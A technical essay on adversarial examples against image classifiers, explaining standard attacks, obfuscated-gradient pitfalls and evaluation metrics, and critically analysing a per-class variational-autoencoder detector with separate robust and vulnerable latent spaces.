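# Variational autoencoders as a defence against adversarial examples: separating benign and adversarial latent distributions

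## Adversarial examples, variational autoencoders and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer where a person would not. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that an image classifier recognises with 98% confidence. After each pixel's brightness changes by at most 4 out of 255 steps, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier puts it in another category.

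A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together. An encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Several research groups have used VAEs to defend classifiers, reasoning that adversarial inputs receive different codes from benign (unaltered) ones. In *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hwang and Shin (2019) proposed one VAE per class with two code spaces, one for benign and one for adversarial inputs, so that the position of a code would reveal an attack. Such a separation may make a classifier hard to fool in general, or only with the attacks its designers tried. Judging which is true requires knowing who attacked the defence, with what budget, and how much they knew about it.

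### Budgets and attackers

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to the input x, and y for the correct label. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The cap ε is the perturbation budget. Without it, replacing the picture with a different one would count as an attack. The norm p determines how the size of the change is measured: ℓ0 is the number of changed pixels, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

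These budgets are not interchangeable, and a defence that holds under one norm may well fail under another. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attacker can shift every pixel by 0.3, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 and an ℓ1 length of 235. An ℓ2 budget of 2.0 allows a change of only 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly, but the attacker can instead use it to turn four pixels from black to white. An ℓ0 budget of 25 allows 25 pixels to change completely. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the 2019 design, tests all three budgets. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is about 0.03, or 8 brightness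 levels out of 256.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, that is, how much each pixel pushes the model's error up or down. A black-box attacker cannot, and has to work from less:

- A transfer attack trains a substitute model on the same data, attacks the substitute and carries the result over to the victim.
- Natural evolution strategies (NES) query the victim at many noisy copies of the input and estimate a gradient from the returned probabilities.
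- The boundary attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the victim already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original while the label stays wrong.

An adaptive attacker has white-box access, knows the defence as well, and aims at every part of it. Suppose a defence computes a suspicion score q and rejects inputs whose score is too high. Where an ordinary attacker maximises the classification loss L (the quantity that training pushes down), an adaptive one maximises

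$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,q(x+\delta),$$

with a weight λ that divides the effort between fooling the classifier and staying below the threshold. Joe and colleagues concede in the 2020 paper that so well informed an adversary is unrealistic, and use one anyway because the test is more thorough. That seems right. A defence that survives only while nobody reads its code rests on secrecy, and secrecy is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

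### Four standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(f(x),y).$$

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because its perturbation has an ℓ∞ budget. If the loss is roughly linear near x with gradient g, the best perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which increases the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can together raise the loss a lot. FGSM's inventors took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks behave too linearly to resist it; one network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Withstanding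 FGSM is weak evidence that a defence works because, as Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the method is designed for speed and does not try to find the smallest perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size α and pulls the result back inside the budget each time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{t}),y\big)\Big).$$

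Here Π is the projection. Under ℓ∞ it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and a further clip keeps the pixel in the valid brightness range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The search starts at x or at a random point within the budget. In a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, the attacker puts that label into the loss and lowers the loss instead of raising it. PGD became the reference attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated robustness as an optimisation problem and argued for security against any attacker who relies on gradients. The number of steps matters a lot. With α = 0.01, forty steps are just enough to cross a budget of 0.3 and change direction a little. Joe and colleagues (2020) used 1,000 steps in their tests, after finding that the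 results settled only somewhere below that number.

The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds momentum to PGD. At each step it multiplies the accumulated direction by a decay factor such as 0.9, adds the new gradient scaled to unit ℓ1 length, and moves the input along the sign of the sum. This smooths out noise, and Guo and colleagues say the method produces adversarial examples that transfer better to other models.

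The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) drops the fixed budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that works. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where Z holds the classifier's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities, t is the label that the attacker wants, and κ sets by how wide a margin t must win. A binary search finds the weight c, and a change of variable (each pixel becomes ½(tanh w + 1) for an unrestricted number w) keeps brightness in range without clipping. The margin κ matters for detectors in particular, because an attacker can raise it to get confident errors instead of borderline ones.

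### The variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) maps each input to a probability distribution, whereas an ordinary autoencoder maps it to a single point. The encoder takes an input x and outputs two vectors of equal length, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which together define a Gaussian q(z|x) over codes z. The space of codes is called the latent space. The decoder takes a code and outputs a distribution p(x|z) over inputs, in practice a reconstructed image x̂ plus an assumption about pixel noise. A prior p(z), usually the standard Gaussian N(0, I) with mean zero and unit variance in every dimension, specifies how codes should be distributed before any input is observed.

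Training needs gradients, and a random draw blocks them: nobody can differentiate "pick a number at random" with respect to the encoder's weights. Kingma and Welling moved the randomness out of the way by writing

$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot\eta,\qquad \eta\sim N(0,I),$$

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The noise η has nothing to do with the weights, so z is now an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ. This is the reparameterisation trick. One draw of η per input sufficed in their experiments, given batches of about 100 inputs.

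The training objective comes from trying to make the data probable. The probability of x under the model, p(x), is an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach when the decoder is a neural network. But p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x) holds for every z, so one may average its logarithm over codes from the encoder and split the result:

$$\begin{aligned}
\log p(x)&=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(z|x)}\Big]\\
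&=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)\\
&\ge\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, which justifies dropping it to reach the last line; that line also uses p(x,z) = p(x|z)p(z). What remains is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its left-hand term rewards faithful rebuilding, and with Gaussian pixel noise of variance s² it equals minus the squared error divided by 2s², up to a constant. The other term penalises codes that stray from the prior. For a Gaussian encoder with J code dimensions and a standard Gaussian prior it has an exact formula:

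$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

In a toy example, the image has three pixels, x = (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), and the code has two dimensions. The encoder outputs μ = (1.0, −0.5) and σ = (0.5, 0.8), and the noise draw is η = (0.4, −1.0), so z = (1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4, −0.5 − 0.8 × 1.0) = (1.2, −1.3). The decoder turns this code into x̂ = (0.8, 0.2, 0.7). Each pixel is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.03. The two code dimensions contribute 0.818 and 0.168 to the KL term, 0.986 in all. The assumed noise variance s² determines whether training mostly favours accurate reconstruction or a small KL term. With s² = 1, the reconstruction term is 0.015 and the KL term dominates the loss, while with s² = 0.01 the same error gives a reconstruction term of 1.5, which is larger than the KL term.

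If an attacker perturbs x so that the encoder outputs μ = (3.0, −2.0) with the same σ, the KL term rises to 6.86, and a detector that rejects anything above, say, 4 would catch the input. The detector could still miss other adversarial inputs, for two reasons. First, the ELBO contains no term for inputs outside the training data, so training on clean images does not directly constrain where the code of an adversarial input falls, and it may fall among the benign ones. Second, the encoder is itself a neural network, which a white-box attacker can differentiate through and mislead. Using the KL term as q in the adaptive objective above, the attacker can look for a perturbation that changes the label and leaves the code near the origin. Experiments are needed to determine whether one exists within the budget.

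### Rejecting an input, and how to score it

Defences pursue one of two goals. Robust classification means giving the right label in spite of the perturbation. The best-known method is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard: generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model their correct labels. Detection means refusing to answer when the input looks wrong. That sounds easier, since a detector need not find the right label, but it changes the terms of the contest. The attacker must now produce a wrong label and acceptance together, while the defender pays for every benign input that the detector turns away. (An attacker who merely wants the system to stop working can also send inputs that it will reject, and the usual metrics ignore this.)

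A detector assigns each input a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, the share of benign inputs rejected. To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Where the score depends on the predicted class, Joe and colleagues (2020) compute one AUC per class and average them, weighting each class by the share of adversarial examples that fall in it.

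Their other metric, the attack success ratio at p% (ASR-p), fixes the detector's threshold so that it wrongly rejects p% of benign inputs. Among the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the detector accepts, ASR-p is the share that an attacker can turn into misclassified inputs that the detector still accepts. Suppose a model classifies 970 of 1,000 images correctly and the detector, at its 1% setting, rejects 10 of those. If the attack turns 192 of the remaining 960 into misclassified images that the detector accepts, ASR-1 is 0.20. The attack success rate in Guo and colleagues' survey is simpler. It is the share of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification, with no detector involved.

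A detector can have a high AUC and still have a high ASR-p. Suppose 95 of 100 benign images have suspicion scores between 0 and 1, and the other five, perhaps smudged digits, score 10. Suppose also that 100 adversarial images all score 5 and all carry wrong labels. An adversarial image outscores a benign one in 95% of pairs, so the AUC is 0.95. But a detector that may reject only 1% of benign images cannot set its threshold below 10, because it would then reject all five smudged digits, so it accepts every attack. At a 5% false positive rate, the threshold can drop to 1 and the detector rejects every attack. The AUC can be high despite the failure at 1% because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, while the ASR-p depends on a threshold set by the highest benign scores.

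Joe and colleagues reported a result close to this toy case in 2020. They attacked an undefended MNIST classifier with untargeted PGD, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, and used the classifier's own class probability as the detection score. The AUC was 0.98, while ASR-1 was 0.85, ASR-2 was 0.56 and ASR-5 was 0.01. Anyone who saw only the AUC would mistake the undefended network for a strong detector. How low the threshold can go in practice depends on traffic. A service that handles a million benign images a day would reject 50,000 of them at the 5% setting.

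### Obfuscated gradients

Like every other measure of empirical robustness, ASR-p can underestimate how vulnerable a defence is. It is defined by whether a successful perturbation exists, but a test shows only whether a particular attack found one. The measured value is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and anything that hampers the attack's search makes the defence look better without making it safer.

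Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how often this had happened. They call a defence's gradients obfuscated when its design leaves gradient-based attacks without a useful direction to follow, and they distinguish three causes. Gradients shatter when a computation step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. They become stochastic when the defence uses randomness at test time, so that one sample gives a poor estimate of the true gradient. They vanish or explode when the defence runs a long iterative computation before producing an output.

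Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, shows shattering at its plainest. It replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A nudge from 0.66 to 0.67 alters nothing, the gradient is zero, and PGD stands still. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, and on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step g with a smooth stand-in. For a preprocessor that returns nearly the same image, the identity function will do:

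$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_{x'}f(x')\big|_{x'=g(x)}.$$

BPDA's gradient directions are slightly wrong, but they suffice over many iterations. On CIFAR10, at a perturbation budget of 0.031, thermometer encoding without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack but 0% under BPDA.

Against randomness the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation t to the input, the attacker maximises the average outcome and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

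$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

estimating the right-hand side from a few samples at each step. A defence by Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers thought an attack over many random choices computationally impossible; their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and EOT brought it to zero. The lesson carries over directly to VAEs. A defence that draws a fresh η for each input has stochastic gradients, and a fair test either averages over many draws or has the defence use the mean μ instead of a sample.

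Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, were as robust as claimed. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, which gives an idea of how robust a working defence was at the time.

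Some of the broken defences resemble the VAE designs. PixelDefend used a generative model to move each input to a more probable image nearby before classification, on the view that adversarial examples lie in improbable regions. The attack reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN does the same with another kind of generative model. The attackers found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, so even a perfect projection onto those outputs would have left them unchanged. Against the actual defence, whose projection is imperfect, their attack succeeded only 45% of the time. High-confidence adversarial examples also evaded a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of distance to neighbouring data points, even though the attack was not adapted to the detector.

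The same paper lists five warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 100%.

The undefended MNIST classifier from the 2020 tests shows the last two. Joe and colleagues also attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.0, which allows any image, and ASR-5 stayed at 0.01. With that budget, an attacker could substitute a clean picture of a different digit, which the detector would accept about 95 times in 100. The true ASR-5 must therefore be near 0.95, so the attack was failing, and the identical result at a budget of 0.4 is no more reliable.

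Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Athalye and colleagues warned that the checks may not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat them as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, which arguably include a VAE that samples its code at test time.

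Reporting results separately for each attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If one attack fools the model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the best attack against it.

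## One autoencoder per class with two latent spaces: the design and its training loss

Joe and colleagues proposed the two-latent-space detector in 2019, based on the hypothesis that an ordinary classifier learns both robust and vulnerable features. A person would recognise robust features, such as strokes, textures and local shapes. Vulnerable features are imperceptible, but the classifier learns them because they help to lower the training loss. To make a 7 pass as a 3, an attacker leaves the strokes alone and adds the vulnerable features of a 3. If the hypothesis is right, all the images that pass as a 3 without looking like one share those features, and an encoder might learn to place them in a region of their own.

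To test the idea, Joe and colleagues trained a classifier only on adversarial images with wrong labels. They attacked an ordinary classifier, stored the adversarial images under the wrong labels it gave them, and trained a discriminator to tell the stored images from benign ones. The next round of attacks had to fool the discriminator too, which pushed the attacks towards features not yet in the collection. After a preset number of rounds, between 2 and 30, they trained a new classifier on the collection. Although a 7 labelled "3" holds no information about the shape of a 3, the new classifier recognised 98% of unaltered MNIST digits when the collection came from CW attacks, 92% when it came from MIM, 85% from PGD and 37% from FGSM. On Fashion MNIST5, a set of small pictures of coats, trousers, sandals, sneakers and bags, its highest accuracy was 78%.

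The new classifier also sorted fresh adversarial images by their wrong labels, with 96% accuracy for CW attacks on MNIST. Joe and colleagues infer from this that adversarial images with the same label come from a common latent distribution, but the experiment shows only that such images share enough for a network to sort them by label. A detector for 3s must instead tell adversarial 3s from real ones. The 98% result is a problem for that task, because a network trained on adversarial 3s but no real ones puts real 3s in the same class. Real 3s must therefore contain the vulnerable features too, and the presence of those features alone cannot separate the two groups.

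### Two codes and two decisions

The detector has a separate VAE for each class c, so MNIST needs ten. Each encoder has two output heads. The robust head E_r produces the mean and standard deviation of a robust code z_r, and the vulnerable head E_v does the same for a vulnerable code z_v. During training, the robust head learns from benign images of class c, and the vulnerable head learns from images of other classes that an attacker has perturbed to be classified as c. One decoder D rebuilds the image from whichever code a flag selects. Both codes have the standard Gaussian N(0, I) as their prior.

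The networks are small. On MNIST, the encoder has three convolutional layers with 16 filters each, and each code has 8 dimensions. The Fashion MNIST5 version doubles the number of filters. For a third dataset, Joe and colleagues collected 2,028 greyscale images of frontal cat and dog faces, each 64 × 64 pixels. The two VAEs for that dataset use 64-dimensional codes.

To classify an image x, the system runs all the VAEs and picks the class under which the robust code is most probable:

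$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\;P_r^c\big(z_r^c(x)\,|\,x\big).$$

With a standard Gaussian prior, the density of a code with J dimensions is

$$N(z\,|\,0,I)=(2\pi)^{-J/2}\,e^{-\|z\|^2/2},$$

which is highest at the origin and falls with distance. The predicted class is therefore the one whose VAE puts z_r closest to the origin. In their experiments Joe and colleagues used a nearest-mean rule in place of the density, because the density's gradient vanishes and would make attacks fail for the wrong reason. If the means in question are those of the priors, all of them zero, the two rules give the same label.

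The detector then looks at the vulnerable code of the predicted class only. It rejects x if

$$P_v^{\hat y}\big(z_v^{\hat y}(x)\,|\,x\big)\;\gg\;P_v^{\hat y}\big(z_v^{\hat y}(x_i)\,|\,x_i\big)$$

for benign images x_i of that class. A threshold sets how far above the benign values is too far.

A toy case with two-dimensional codes shows both steps. The VAE for 3s gives an image a robust code of length 0.5, with density 0.140, and the VAE for 8s gives it a robust code of length 2.5, with density 0.007, so the predicted label is 3. Suppose real 3s usually have vulnerable codes of length 3, with density 0.0018, but this image's vulnerable code has length 0.6, with density 0.133. This density is about 75 times the usual value, so the detector rejects the image.

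An attacker therefore needs a perturbation that brings z_r close to the origin in the VAE of some wrong class while keeping z_v away from the origin in the same VAE. The defence depends on benign images having vulnerable codes far from the origin. If real 3s also had vulnerable codes near the origin, those codes would not distinguish them from adversarial 3s.

### Deriving the loss

Joe and colleagues describe training as a game between an attacker who chooses δ within the budget S and a defender who chooses the parameters θ of each VAE:

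$$\min_{\theta^c}\max_{\delta\in S}\;\log P_r^c(x+\delta)+\log\big(1-P_v^c(x+\delta)\big).$$

The attacker wants the perturbed image to be probable as a robust example of class c and improbable as a vulnerable one, and the defender wants the reverse. Taken alone, the game has a useless solution: the defender can give every image, benign or not, a robust probability near zero. The training objective rules this out by adding terms for benign images. Let x_b be a benign image of class c, and x_a an image of another class that an attacker has perturbed to pass as c. The defender maximises

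$$\begin{aligned}
L^c=\;&\log P_r^c(x_b)+\log P_v^c(x_a)\\
&+\log\big(1-P_r^c(x_a)\big)+\log\big(1-P_v^c(x_b)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The upper line rewards each head for fitting its own kind of image, and the lower line penalises it for also fitting the other kind.

For the upper line, the derivation of Kingma and Welling applies to each logarithm separately, and the sum of two lower bounds is a lower bound on the sum:

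$$\begin{aligned}
\log P_r^c(x_b)+\log P_v^c(x_a)\;\ge\;&\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_b|z_r)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_r(z|x_b)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)\\
&+\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_a|z_v)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_v(z|x_a)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The lower line is not bounded in this way. P_r^c(x_a) is a density over images, so it can exceed 1, and log(1 − P) is then undefined. Joe and colleagues replace it with the expected density of the code given the image, dropping a factor of P_r^c(x_a), and then replace that with the prior density N(z|0, I) at the code the encoder outputs. Neither replacement preserves an inequality. The usual ELBO derivation would not work here either, because a lower bound on log(1 − P) requires an upper bound on P, and the ELBO gives a lower one. The result, which they call an ELBO of L^c, is an ELBO only for the upper line, plus a heuristic penalty for the lower one.

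After a change of sign, the loss for each VAE is

$$\begin{aligned}
l^c=\;&\|x_b-D(z_r(x_b))\|^2+\|x_a-D(z_v(x_a))\|^2\\
&+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\mu_{r,j}^2+\sigma_{r,j}^2-1-\log\sigma_{r,j}^2\big)\Big|_{x_b}\\
&+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\mu_{v,j}^2+\sigma_{v,j}^2-1-\log\sigma_{v,j}^2\big)\Big|_{x_a}\\
&-\beta\Big[\log\big(1-N(z_r(x_a)|0,I)\big)+\log\big(1-N(z_v(x_b)|0,I)\big)\Big],
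\end{aligned}$$

with α = 1 and β = 100 in every experiment. The reconstruction errors make both codes informative. The KL terms pull the robust codes of benign images and the vulnerable codes of adversarial images towards the origin. The penalties are meant to push the opposite pairings away from it: the robust codes of adversarial images and the vulnerable codes of benign ones.

Every term of l^c grows as the model gets worse, so training has to minimise it. The paper's pseudocode has "maximizing l^c", which would train the decoder to produce the worst reconstruction it could. This must be a mistake, presumably a confusion with L^c, which the defender does maximise. It affects only someone implementing the method from the pseudocode.

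The shared decoder is a more serious problem. A VAE's prior and decoder alone determine the probability it assigns to an image; the encoder only helps train them. Here both codes have the same prior and decoder. If the decoder receives only the selected code, P_r^c(x) and P_v^c(x) are the same function, yet the objective rewards a high P_v^c(x_a) and a low P_r^c(x_a). Worse, two encoder heads that inferred codes perfectly would give identical outputs for every image, leaving nothing to detect. The contradiction disappears if the decoder's input also indicates which code was selected, for example because the two codes enter at different positions. The description of the flag doesn't specify whether it does. In either case the detector scores encoder outputs, so any useful separation has to arise in the two heads, and the penalties are the only loss terms that directly encourage it.

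### How large the penalties are

The penalties are tiny. The figures that follow are calculated from the paper's printed formula and do not appear in the paper. A penalty is largest when the wrong kind of image is encoded exactly at the origin, where the Gaussian density is (2π)^(−J/2). This density shrinks quickly as the code length J increases.

| Code dimensions J | Highest density | Largest penalty with β = 100 |
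|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 50.9 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 17.3 |
| 8 (MNIST, Fashion MNIST5) | 0.00064 | 0.064 |
| 64 (cats and dogs) | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁴ |

With β = 100, the penalty is severe in one or two dimensions but very small in eight, where even 0.064 overstates the typical penalty. Suppose a head fails completely and gives the wrong images codes that follow N(0, I), as it does for the right ones. Codes drawn from an eight-dimensional Gaussian rarely fall near the origin, where the density is highest; their squared length averages 8. The average density at these codes is (4π)^(−4), or about 0.00004, so the average penalty is about 0.004.

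The other terms are far larger. For example, an MNIST image might have a reconstruction that is off by 0.1 at every pixel and a code with a squared mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in every dimension.

| Term, for one image | Size |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, summed over 784 pixels | 7.84 |
| Reconstruction error, averaged over 784 pixels | 0.01 |
| KL term, 8 dimensions | 18.5 |
| Penalty, at its largest | 0.064 |
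| Penalty, on average, for a head that accepts every wrong image | 0.004 |

The table lists the reconstruction error twice because Joe and colleagues call it a pixel-wise mean squared error, but their formula is a sum. The choice changes the model considerably because the weight of the reconstruction error relative to the KL term reflects how much pixel noise the model assumes, as *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains. Summing the squared errors is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of 0.5, while averaging them over 784 pixels is equivalent to assuming a variance of 392. That is a standard deviation of about 20, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

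Under that second assumption, the codes would hold almost no information about the image. A decoder that always outputs uniform mid-grey has an average squared error of at most 0.25, so even a perfect code could not reduce the error by more than that. But a single code dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the KL term. The loss would therefore be lowest if the encoder ignored the input and output the prior for every image. This makes the sum the more plausible reading, and with it the typical penalty is thousands of times smaller than the reconstruction error. With the average, the typical penalty is still less than half the reconstruction error.

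A small loss term can still affect training. The KL terms act on z_r for benign images and on z_v for adversarial ones, and the penalties act on the opposite pairings, so an encoder with enough capacity could satisfy all of them at once. But the same weights produce all four codes, and the stronger gradients dominate the updates to those weights. For a given code z, the KL term pulls towards the origin with a gradient of length ‖z‖, while the penalty pushes away with a gradient of length β‖z‖N/(1 − N). In eight dimensions, the push is at most 6.4% of the pull, and it is about 0.1% at the typical distance of √8 from the origin.

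For the cat and dog model, a computer using 32-bit or 64-bit numbers rounds 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻²⁶ to exactly 1, so the computed penalty is zero and the gradient is too small to change any weight.

If the program followed the printed formula, the loss contained no effective term that kept benign images out of the vulnerable region or adversarial images out of the robust one. Any separation would depend on how each head happens to treat images it was never trained on, and so would ordinary classification. Each VAE is trained on benign images of its own class and perturbed images of the others, never on clean images of other classes, so only the penalty on z_r(x_a) trains the VAE for 3s to keep a 7 away from the origin. Yet the published accuracy on benign images is between 96% and 98%, which would be surprising if ten separately trained networks had reached it by luck.

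It seems more likely that the program differed slightly from the formula. If the program averaged the eight one-dimensional densities instead of multiplying them, the largest penalty would be 51 for codes of any length. If it left out the constant (2π)^(−J/2), the penalty would grow without limit near the origin. Either version could separate the codes, but nobody outside the group can tell whether the program used one of them. Joe and colleagues submitted the paper as a preprint on 10 September 2019. Its public record links to no code, and no repository for the detector appears to exist. They built their attacks on published software, so the attacks are easier to reconstruct than the defence. Anyone who programs the detector from the paper has to choose a penalty and may end up testing a different defence.

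### The training loop

The adversarial images x_a come from attacks on the VAEs themselves, and these attacks take the detector into account. To an ordinary attack loss Joe and colleagues add a term for slipping past the detector,

$$l_{\text{pass}}=\max\Big(0,\;P_v^{\hat y}\big(z_v^{\hat y}(x_a)|x_a\big)-\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[P_v^{\hat y}\big(z_v^{\hat y}(x_i)|x_i\big)\big]\Big),$$

where the expectation runs over benign images of the predicted class. The term is positive while the image looks more vulnerable than an average benign one, and zero once it does not, at which point the attacker can spend the rest of the budget on the label. A coefficient γ sets its weight. Training then proceeds as follows for each class c:

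1. Start with an empty set X_v of adversarial images for the class.
2. Attack the current VAE, starting from benign images of all other classes, and add the results to X_v.
3. Train the VAE to distinguish the benign images of class c from everything in X_v.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the attack no longer finds an image that passes.

Because X_v only grows, the VAE keeps training on old attacks and is less likely to forget them. Each model trains against one kind of attack, either MIM or CW. On MNIST, the MIM version uses an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 and 3,000 steps of size 0.001. If each round attacks every eligible image among the 60,000 in the training set, the ten classes together require about 1.6 billion gradient computations per round, which may explain why the datasets are so small.

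The attack starts from images of other classes to keep real 3s out of the set of fake ones. This may not be enough with a budget of 0.5, because the attacker can turn any pixel, black or white, into mid-grey. The attacker can dim the strokes of a 7 to half brightness and draw a 3 next to them at the same brightness, or erase the picture altogether. Some images in X_v may therefore contain a visible 3, and training on them teaches the vulnerable head to treat genuine strokes as a sign of attack. The problem is milder on the cat and dog faces, where the training budget is 0.2.

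If P_v is the printed Gaussian density, l_pass has the same weakness as the penalties, because it is the difference between two numbers that each cannot exceed 0.00064 in eight dimensions, or 2.9 × 10⁻²⁶ in 64. MIM uses only the gradient's sign, so l_pass influences a pixel only where its gradient outweighs that of the classification loss. For eight-dimensional codes, γ would have to be in the thousands to make that common. The training attacks used no binary search for γ, and the later test attacks used three search steps. An attacker with too small a γ would effectively ignore the detector, be detected more often than necessary, and end the training loop early.

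Any such weakness matters more because of the stopping rule. Training ends when one attack, with one set of parameters, finds no adversarial images. This can happen because none exist or because the attack's gradient has become useless, so the loop cannot distinguish a robust VAE from one with obfuscated gradients. In later tests, a CW attack with 12,000 steps still succeeded 28% of the time against the MNIST model trained against CW attacks of 1,000 steps, though it needed large distortions.

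### Must the defender win?

Joe and colleagues offer an argument that the loop has to end in the defender's favour. The VAE has a finite number of parameters, so the set of vulnerable features is finite, and a defender who collects some of them in every round will eventually have them all. (Their conclusion is more cautious, and says that they cannot guarantee a panacea.)

Besides a finite number of features, the argument requires that every round remove at least one feature, that removed features stay removed, and that training create no new ones. The last condition is doubtful because a feature is vulnerable relative to a particular set of weights, and step 3 changes the weights. The attacker in the next round faces a different network, which may have weaknesses that the old one did not.

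A finite set of adversarial examples can also be too large to be useful. Suppose that learning one adversarial image made the VAE reject every image within 0.1 of it at each pixel, which is a generous assumption. Covering all possible MNIST images would then require examples with every combination of five brightness levels per pixel, or 5⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 548 digits.

Alternating updates to the attacker and the classifier may not converge, even with a handful of features. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analyse a linear classifier in which each feature has a mean of +μ in one class and −μ in the other. They call a feature non-robust if the budget ε is at least as large as |μ|, since the attacker can then move the class averages across the boundary. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If the classifier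 gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the positive class down to an average of −0.2, and retraining makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the same class up to +0.4, retraining makes the weight positive again, and the cycle repeats. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough non-robust features and strong enough regularisation, the weights never converge. A robust solution exists that gives all non-robust features zero weight, but alternating best responses fail to reach it.

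Their defender responds only to the latest attack, whereas the two-latent-space detector trains on all the attacks so far. This is an advantage, and it brings the loop closer to fictitious play, in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium under fictitious play in finite zero-sum games, but the attacker may still succeed some of the time at that equilibrium. The theorem also does not cover the VAE game, because it has continuous choices and approximate training on both sides.

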